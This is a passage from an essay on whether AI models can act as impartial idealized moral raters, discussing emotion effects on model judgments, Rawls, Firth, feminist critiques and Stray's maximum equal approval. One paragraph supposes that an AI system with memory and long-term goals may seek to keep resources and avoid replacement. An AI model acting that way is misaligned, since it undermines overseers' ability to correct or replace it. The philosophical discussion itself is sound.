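So models do take relationships into account, though they seem to give them less weight than people do. Neither study directly tests a rater's impartiality, because the models in the hostage case chose as if they were the person with the family. A more direct test would be to ask models whether a stranger was right to kill the gang's leader, while varying whose family was held hostage.

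### Emotional wording

Sauter and Schirmer also found that vivid descriptions of suffering, such as "terrified screams", shifted the models' choices, again mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and people's choices by about 10. A model choosing between the treatment plans might likewise favor plan B more if the request described the third group's last year in painful detail and gave only figures for the others.

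Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed the feelings of the person telling the story instead. They took first-person accounts of disputed behavior, such as buying a purebred puppy rather than adopting from a shelter, and added phrases like "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the behavior was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them.

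A second set of stories paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to both claims and counted how often the unreasonable claims received higher ratings on average than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed (positive / negative emotion) |
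|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The changes in rating may be reasonable, because a narrator's feelings can be evidence about their motives, and even a judge with no emotions could take that evidence into account. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it raised the models' ratings, as it often does with human judges. The reversals are harder to defend, because the same feeling accompanied both claims. They were rare in the two most capable models, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a strong model.

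Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. Their average ratings rose slightly, from 3.8 to about 4.0 with positive emotions and 4.1 with negative ones, and only one person showed the pattern common among the models. Four people are too few to tell how human raters in general would respond.

None of this shows that a model feels anything. The traces of emotion that researchers have found inside models are traces of the emotion in a text. Saim and Jiang cite a 2025 study by Dario Di Palma and colleagues, who could detect whether text was positive or negative from the internal layers of LLaMA models. A system needs some information of this kind to summarize a novel, but having it is different from feeling the emotion, just as noting that a letter is angry is different from being angry.

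Having no emotions guarantees that emotions add no weight to a human rater's verdict, but it doesn't guarantee this for an AI model. The model may feel nothing, and so fully satisfy strong dispassion, yet still give extra weight to whatever a text describes with feeling, because it learned from people who did. A developer who wants to keep pity out of the weighting therefore has to check the model's verdicts, even if they know the model has no feelings.

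Developers can also adjust a model in ways that would be impossible with a person. Sauter and Schirmer found that a pattern in models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) corresponds to sensitivity to context. They could reliably make a model more or less sensitive by strengthening or weakening this pattern. They suggest that a legal AI system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more, but someone still has to decide how much a vivid description of suffering should count.

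### Having no biography

These results suggest that calling an AI model impartial can mean either that it has no life of its own for a verdict to affect or that its verdicts don't favor anyone. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) starts from the first meaning. A language model has no inherited wealth, skin color, citizenship or childhood, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. Unlike a rich person behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, it has no lifetime of experience as a rich person to set aside.

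The model may instead have what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". Rawls's veil hides people's identities, whereas a model learns from descriptions of many identities without having any of them. It can present the arguments of landlords and tenants, or of colonizers and the colonized, and might weigh them without belonging to either side.

Neuman avoids claiming that models are impartial in this way, and describes four processes that could produce the same fair-sounding answer. The model might be reasoning from principles that ignore identity, as Rawls intended. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text. It might be repeating the views of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote a large share of that text. Or its developers might have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion.

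To tell these apart, Neuman proposes varying the model's assigned identity. Researchers would ask for a judgment with no identity assigned, then tell the model that it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker, and then that it doesn't know which it will be. They would also use invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, to keep familiar associations from influencing the answer. Another test would make a historically dominant group the worst off, which in the treatment case means placing its members in the third group. A model that cares about the worst-off should favor plan B as strongly as before, but one that has only learned which groups usually deserve sympathy might not.

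The comparison should also include base models, which have learned only to predict text, and models that have had further training to make them helpful and safe. If both give the same impartial answers, the impartiality probably comes from the text they learned from. If it appears only after the further training, it probably comes from the developer. According to the abstract, the paper will include data from people, base models and further-trained models, but the second draft contains only the design of the test.

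The study of witnesses offers a little evidence that developers' choices can shape how much weight a model gives to loyalty. It compared versions of OLMo, an open model, that had received different kinds of further training. The kind of training and the size of the model both affected the gap between its answers about what people should do and its answers about what they would do. Every version had received some further training, so the comparison doesn't show how a base model would answer.

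A model can also serve interests that aren't its own. If a company trains a model with raters who prefer the company's products, the model may learn to favor those products. Changing the model's role wouldn't necessarily reveal this bias, because a preference that the model applies in every role passes the swap test, as the elitist's preference does.

Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own answers. But if the models were trained on similar text and their developers rewarded similar ways of answering, they may share conventions that none of them would flag.

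Even the lack of personal stakes may be temporary. Neuman points out that a chatbot that only gives advice has no position to protect, but a system with a lasting memory, a long-term goal and a job in an organization may have reasons to keep its resources and avoid replacement in order to reach that goal. It could then become an interested party in decisions about oversight or budgets, whether or not it feels anything. Neuman suggests that a veil of ignorance for such decisions would also have to hide from the choosers whether they would turn out to be human or machine.

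## Whether impartiality brings in contested moral commitments

A developer can measure whether a rater's verdicts change when people trade places, but the measurement doesn't show which changes are faults. Few people object when a verdict changes with a patient's diagnosis, but nearly everyone objects when it changes with the patient's race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "bias" a loaded term because using it implies that the judge should have ignored the influence. Impartiality in the broadest sense has no such implication. The encyclopedia gives the example of a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity. He is impartial about their jobs and religions, but he deserves no moral credit for it.

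A developer has to choose between a thin definition of the idealized rater, which uses no moral terms, and a thick one, which includes virtues such as fairness or compassion. A thinly defined rater may reach verdicts that hardly anyone could accept. Adding virtues to the definition can rule out those verdicts, but it assumes part of the moral view that the rater was supposed to supply.

### The sincere racist

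The usual test case for thin definitions is a racist who believes that one race's well-being matters more than that of others, and that everyone ought to agree, including the people who would be worse off.

Suppose such a rater judges the treatment plans and counts the first group's years at a fifth of their value because of those patients' race. Plan A then scores (0.2 × 10 + 10 + 1) / 2.2 ≈ 5.9 and plan B scores 6, so the rater chooses plan B. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group would choose the same plan, so we can't detect the racism from the verdict alone.

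Firth's traits would exclude most actual racists. People usually defend racism with false claims about other races, which an omniscient rater would not believe, and strong dispassion would remove hatred. But a racist could treat race as a basic reason to discount someone's interests, without false beliefs or hatred. Such a person could be perfectly consistent, have no stake in the verdict, and even belong to the race whose interests they discount. There may be very few people like this, but a definition of right and wrong has to cover them too.

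Many philosophers have hoped to exclude the racist by requiring, as Hare did, that moral judgments be universalizable. The encyclopedia describes a logical version of this requirement, in addition to the weak and strong readings listed in the table as minimal and psychological.

| Version | What it requires | The sincere racist | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The judge believes that the judgment is correct from every perspective | Passes | Excludes very little |
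| Psychological | The judge would also endorse the judgment if they occupied any other perspective | Almost certainly fails | Nearly every other moral judgment fails too |
| Logical | The judge can will the principle as a universal law without contradiction | May pass, since the principle needn't contradict itself | Seems to allow some bad principles and forbid some good ones |

The logical version comes from Immanuel Kant. He thought it showed that people have a duty to help one another, but the argument is doubtful. Someone who never helps others could will without contradiction that everybody behave the same way, though this would be unwise because they might need help one day. The philosopher David Wiggins also pointed out that generously forgiving a debt seems to fail Kant's test, because if every creditor always did so, there would soon be no real debts to forgive.

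Anonymity does better because it excludes the racist's verdict without using any moral words. But the racist could ask to include race in the description of each position, as the elitist asked to include wealth, and the reason for refusing is that race doesn't matter morally. So a definition can contain no moral words and still require a moral judgment to apply it.

### Circular definitions and contested ones

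A developer could instead ask for a rater who ignores whatever ought not to count. John Stuart Mill defined impartiality in much this way in 1861, as being influenced only by the considerations that "ought to influence" the case. Nobody can apply this definition without already knowing which considerations those are, and it doesn't even exclude racists, who think that race is one of them.

C. D. Broad worried in 1959 that ideal observer theories could become circular in a similar way. If an observer is ideal because it always judges properly, and a proper judgment is whatever an ideal observer would say, the definition doesn't favor any verdict over another. An AI system would have the same trouble if it were told to predict what an unbiased rater would say. Unless the developer explains what counts as bias, the system has to rely on whatever idea of bias it picked up in training.

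A definition of impartiality can avoid this circle and still be contested. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* reports a recurrent charge that the theory is circular because being impartial is already a positive moral ideal. This charge combines two complaints, that the definition is circular and that it takes a moral position. The swap test isn't circular, because anyone can apply it without knowing which plan is right. But a developer who requires raters to pass it has decided that a judge's own attachments shouldn't affect the verdict, which is a moral position. The encyclopedia discusses whether an ideal observer should be loyal to her country. It's unclear why foreigners should follow her if she is, or how she could be an example to anyone if she is above loyalty.

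Even people who accept impartiality disagree about whether it involves equality. The philosopher David Gauthier based his 1986 theory of morality on a bargain among fully informed, rational people. He called the result impartial, but denied that equality was a fundamental concern, because impartial practices respect "the inequalities among them as well as the equalities". Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to stop people from using such inequalities to get a better deal. Since both philosophers claim that their theories are impartial, a developer who asks only for impartiality hasn't chosen between the two theories.

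### Whose viewpoint becomes the standard

In 1990, the American political theorist Iris Marion Young rejected impartiality as a fiction, arguing that everyone judges from a particular position in society. In her view, a judge has to understand the social setting of a real moral problem to reason about it, and has to care about the outcome to want to solve it. Young also thought that people in different social positions can't fully empathize with one another, because "if that were possible then the social locations would not be different".

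That last step seems hasty, because two people who lead different lives have different positions even if each understands the other's life very well. A developer could also reply that an idealized rater is imaginary, and so can have complete understanding by definition. But the people who predict the rater's verdict do have social positions, and AI models learn from text written by people who have them. Marilyn Friedman adds that someone who reached the impartial viewpoint would have no independent way to confirm it. So Young's argument weakens confidence in predictions of the rater's verdict more than it weakens the ideal itself.

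The encyclopedia suggests that a judge can be impartial while still judging from a particular viewpoint. People can try to become less parochial by listening to as many different voices as possible, which is close to Sen's open impartiality.

In 1987, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib called universal moral theories from Hobbes to Rawls "substitutionalist" because, she argued, they treat the experience of one group, white men who own property or at least have a profession, as the standard human case. Susan Moller Okin and other feminist critics found an example in Rawls's early work, which mostly considered justice between the heads of households and so barely covered injustice within a family, such as an unfair division of housework. Rawls later changed some of his views in response.

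Benhabib's charge applies to Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal. Suppose the third group's extra years would involve using a wheelchair. People predicting the verdict of a "normal" rater may imagine someone who walks, and assume that this person would value those years less. An omniscient and omnipercipient rater would know what such years are like for the patients, but the prediction could still be wrong, and no one involved may notice.

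Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that Rawls's veil of ignorance favors some ways of life. The veil hides people's ideas of a good life because they would never agree on principles otherwise, but Nagel thought those ideas were morally relevant. In his view, the original position presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, in which the best thing for anyone is to follow their own path without interference. That conception suits people with private ambitions better than people who value a way of life that a whole community has to share.

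For example, suppose the patients come from one close village and would rather have six more years together than lose a third of their neighbors after one year. They have a reason to choose plan B that doesn't depend on giving priority to the worst-off. A rater who counts only each patient's own years will miss this reason. Harsanyi's observer would notice it, because he takes on the patients' preferences, so the objection is to what Rawls's veil hides and doesn't apply to every kind of impartiality.

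Liberals have tried to show that their framework is fair to people who don't share their values. Nagel suggested in 1987 that someone can reasonably hold a religious or moral belief and still think it unreasonable to base public policy on it. Brian Barry and Joseph Raz asked why the doubts that keep such a belief out of politics shouldn't also weaken it in private, and Nagel later came to doubt his own argument. Barry argued instead that nobody can claim to be certain of such beliefs. Many believers are certain, so critics called Barry's claim another partisan view. Barry answered that the test is whether anyone can reasonably reject the claim. He may be right, but people also disagree about what is reasonable.

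### Why remove the rater's stake?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what could justify improving a judge whose verdicts create the truth. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge the watch's batteries, because there is a correct time, which a run-down watch may fail to show. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a fully charged watch would be no more accurate than a run-down one.

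If an independent fact makes one of the treatment plans right, a rater's love for the mother can lead the rater to favor a different one. In the lawsuit experiments, for example, if there was a correct figure for a fair settlement, having a stake misled at least one side. On the constitutive reading, however, the rater's reactions determine which plan is right, so there is no right answer for the rater's love to distort until the developer has chosen the rater's traits.

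Sobel has a reply, but it is about information. He defends theories on which a person's desires determine what is good for that person. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, not as it would be. Correcting her picture requires facts about what the marriage would be like, but no separate fact about what is good for her. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

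Even if Sobel is right, his argument supports omniscience and omnipercipience but not disinterest. The rater with the sick mother understands plan B perfectly and wants it for what it really is. A theory of what is good for the rater should keep the rater's love for their mother, since that love helps determine what is good for them. If a theory of what is morally right removes it, the theory needs a reason other than Sobel's.

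### Three replies

Firth would justify the impartiality requirement by pointing out that people already dismiss moral judgments when the judge has a stake. This is a good reply to the charge that the requirement is arbitrary.

Enoch considered a similar argument. As Ben-Moshe explains, one of his examples is someone who praises lifelong solitude without understanding what it involves. Other people discount this praise, which suggests that they do idealize judges. But Enoch thinks they discount it because they assume there is a truth about solitude that an ignorant person may get wrong. If he is right, the same practice that supports disinterest counts against the constitutive view, on which verdicts create the truth. A developer can still accept that result if they use the rater only as evidence of what is right.

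Ben-Moshe tries to show how people could arrive at the standard from ordinary life, without any prior moral truth. A child enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until he remembers that his brother drew it. Later he isn't quite satisfied even when she praises his own work, because she has a stake in praising him. He starts to want the opinion of someone who knows the facts and has no such stake. Adults similarly correct one another's moral judgments for ignorance and partiality, and come to imagine a spectator free of both. Ben-Moshe argues that because moral assessment consisted of people's approval to begin with, this spectator's approval determines what is right.

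The example may help Enoch more than Ben-Moshe. The natural reason to prefer an outside judge is that the drawing has merits and flaws that a mother may overlook, and Ben-Moshe describes such a judge as better placed to assess the drawing's merits. That makes the judge, like the charged watch, a good way to find something out. Ben-Moshe grants that he hasn't conclusively ruled out independent moral facts.

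He also accepts that his theory starts with a commitment to impartiality, but he considers it a modest one. Even a slaveholder who is fair only to other slaveholders has this commitment, so the theory doesn't start by assuming equal concern for everyone.

This explains well how decent people come to include outsiders. But a sincere racist could learn the same facts and still exclude people because of their race. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator rejects slavery because the spectator doesn't arbitrarily limit whose interests count. The racist denies that the limit is arbitrary, and to answer him we have to say that race is a bad reason for excluding someone. The commitment therefore needs a moral judgment to grow from a small one into a universal one.

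In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall explicitly includes moral traits in the definition of an ideal observer. In one version he suggests, an act is right if an "unimpaired, omniscient virtuous observer" would approve of it. This excludes the racist, assuming that racism is a vice. It also answers the complaint that ideal observers are too detached, because compassion and benevolence would make the observer attentive to the people involved.

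Kawall admits that his proposal requires an independent account of the virtues. If virtues are defined as whatever leads people to act rightly, Broad's circularity problem returns. Kawall notes in his dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), that virtue theorists often describe the virtues as traits that people need for a good human life. That definition would avoid the circularity, though people disagree about what a good life is.

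Kawall recommends predicting such an observer's verdicts by looking at admirable people. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. If a well-informed, virtuous person devoted her life to fighting poverty, a virtuous observer would probably approve of that work. This advice is reasonable when people agree about whom to admire. But someone who admires a general and someone who admires a pacifist will predict different verdicts about a war, and they can't resolve the disagreement by looking at the people they admire.

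### Whether knowledge is neutral

Requiring knowledge seems less morally contentious than requiring impartiality, because nearly everyone agrees that a false belief discredits a judgment. Even the sincere racist would want the rater to have the right diagnoses. People are less likely to agree about which facts deserve attention.

Accurate summaries of the treatment case can favor different plans. Plan A looks better if a summary reports that it provides 21 years for every three patients and plan B provides 18, but worse if the summary reports only that plan A leaves a third of the patients with a single year. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that nobody can present the facts without some criterion for which facts matter most. It cites a 1949 manual for CIA analysts that defined the objective situation as a "hypothetical omniscient Being" would understand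 it. More recent thinking about intelligence work holds that analysts need a framework to draw any meaning from incomplete data, and that every framework has biases.

An omniscient rater could avoid choosing among facts by knowing all of them, but it still has to treat some as more important than others. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, whom Kawall quotes, asked how we should imagine "the salience and priority for God of what God sees". Kawall answers that we have no reason to expect an ideal observer to care about bizarre things, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri when it judges a white lie. That is fair, but it doesn't settle the treatment case, where both summaries contain ordinary facts that sensible people care about.

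Requiring the rater to imagine everything vividly doesn't remove the problem either, since a rater who imagined every fact equally vividly would still have to decide how much each one counts. Imagining everything vividly may also be impossible. Sobel argued in earlier work that nobody could gain an accurate impression of all their possible first kisses, because after experiencing many they could no longer experience one as a first. Similarly, a rater who has already imagined a thousand patients' last years may be unable to imagine the next with the shock it would have for someone facing death for the first time.

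Some feminist critics go further and question the ideal of a thinker who sees everything, which Donna Haraway called "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Griffioen, in *Nowhere Men and Divine I's*, argues that philosophers of religion often describe the rational, objective thinker in terms that resemble the unlimited qualities they attribute to God. She thinks this picture reflects particular values and has helped marginalize other voices. Her argument concerns theology and doesn't show that false beliefs are harmless, but it gives developers a reason to ask who decided what an objective summary looks like.

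Epistemic traits are therefore less contested than disinterest or equal concern, but applying them isn't neutral. Even if the developer doesn't specify which facts the imaginary rater attends to, the people or models predicting its verdict have to give some facts priority over others.

### Ways to specify the rater

One response is not to specify an ideal rater at all. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, points out that developers already improve language models without a complete picture of justice. They collect judgments about which of two answers is better and correct serious harms as they find them. This approach is often sensible, but it doesn't help with the decisions idealized raters are meant for, where ordinary raters can't tell which answer is better. Pattison also expects ideals may become useful again for long-term planning and for alignment across cultures.

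A developer who does want a specification has at least four options.

| Specification | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thin traits only | Ignorance, personal stakes and emotion are the main faults in a judge | Admits a calm, well-informed racist, and doesn't choose between averaging and helping the worst-off |
| Openly declared moral traits | The developer has chosen the right virtues and can recognize them | People who reject those virtues have little reason to accept the verdicts |
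| Panel of differently situated raters | Members will notice one another's biases | Misses biases that everyone shares, and depends on who has a seat and how the panel votes |
| Approval across opposed groups | People on every side of a dispute deserve equal respect | Someone has to decide which groups count as sides |

Declaring a rater's moral traits lets other people see what they are being asked to accept. Campbell, for instance, defines moral value by the response of a "properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal spectator". Anyone who thinks that justice sometimes matters more than benevolence can dispute the word "benevolent". They would find it harder to object to a company that asked for an "objective" rater and privately decided what that meant. But benevolence alone doesn't determine how to compare one patient's gain with another's loss, so a developer who wants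 definite verdicts will have to declare more moral traits.

A panel partly answers Young and Benhabib, because no single viewpoint has to represent all the others. Friedman's emphasis on dialogue also supports using one. But the developer has to decide which differences matter, because a panel can't have a member for every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with two possibilities each already make 32 combinations. The result also depends on the voting rule, even when the rules being compared treat voters equally, as majority rule and unanimity do. Suppose that three patients from each group vote on the treatment plans, and each votes for the plan that gives them more years of life. Plan A wins by six votes to three under majority rule, but neither plan passes if the panel must be unanimous.

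For controversial questions, Stray proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers show an AI system's answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective, not whether it is the answer they wanted. The best answer is one that the same percentage of people on each side approve of, with that percentage as high as possible. Developers could train a model to predict people's judgments, much as they now train reward models. Stray based the idea on Wikipedia's policy of describing a dispute so that all the major participants can agree that the text presents their views accurately.

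Maximum equal approval, which allows an answer to be persuasive as long as both sides consider it fair, is a better standard of neutrality than having no effect on people's votes. In a 2024 experiment that Stray describes, conversations with several language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Training a model to have no such effect would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

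The method still contains a rule for distributing approval. Suppose that side 1 has 70% of the public and side 2 has 30%, and that surveys produce these results for three possible answers:

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Y | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Z | 60% | 75% | 64.5% |

A developer who counts each person equally will choose X. One who insists on equal percentages will choose Y, even though both sides approve of Z more. One who applies Rawls's rule for the worst-off to approval will make the lowest approval as high as possible, and so choose Z. Stray's description includes both equal percentages and the highest level that all sides can reach together, so it could support Y or Z. Either choice gives a member of the smaller side more influence than a member of the larger one, which Stray welcomes as a protection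 for minorities.

Somebody must also decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. A group could try to look larger than it is by planting text in a model's training data. The method may also do little when people are very divided, because they tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as hostile to their side. For a question about the war in Gaza, Stray imagines that the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

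Sincere racists could qualify as a side in a dispute if there were enough of them. Stray's moral premise is that, in the absence of other knowledge, people with differing opinions deserve equal respect, even if some of their opinions are harmful. He also thinks developers are right to build moral commitments into AI systems, and notes that they already train chatbots not to give racist answers. So the developer has to decide which disputes call for equal approval and which a moral commitment has already settled. Stray recognizes that fairness can require more than neutrality, especially when one side has much more power than the other.

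Equal approval is also easier to apply to an explanation than to a decision. An AI system could describe the treatment plans in a way that patients in all three groups consider fair, by giving both the case for more total years and the case for helping those who have least. But the hospital would still have to choose one plan.
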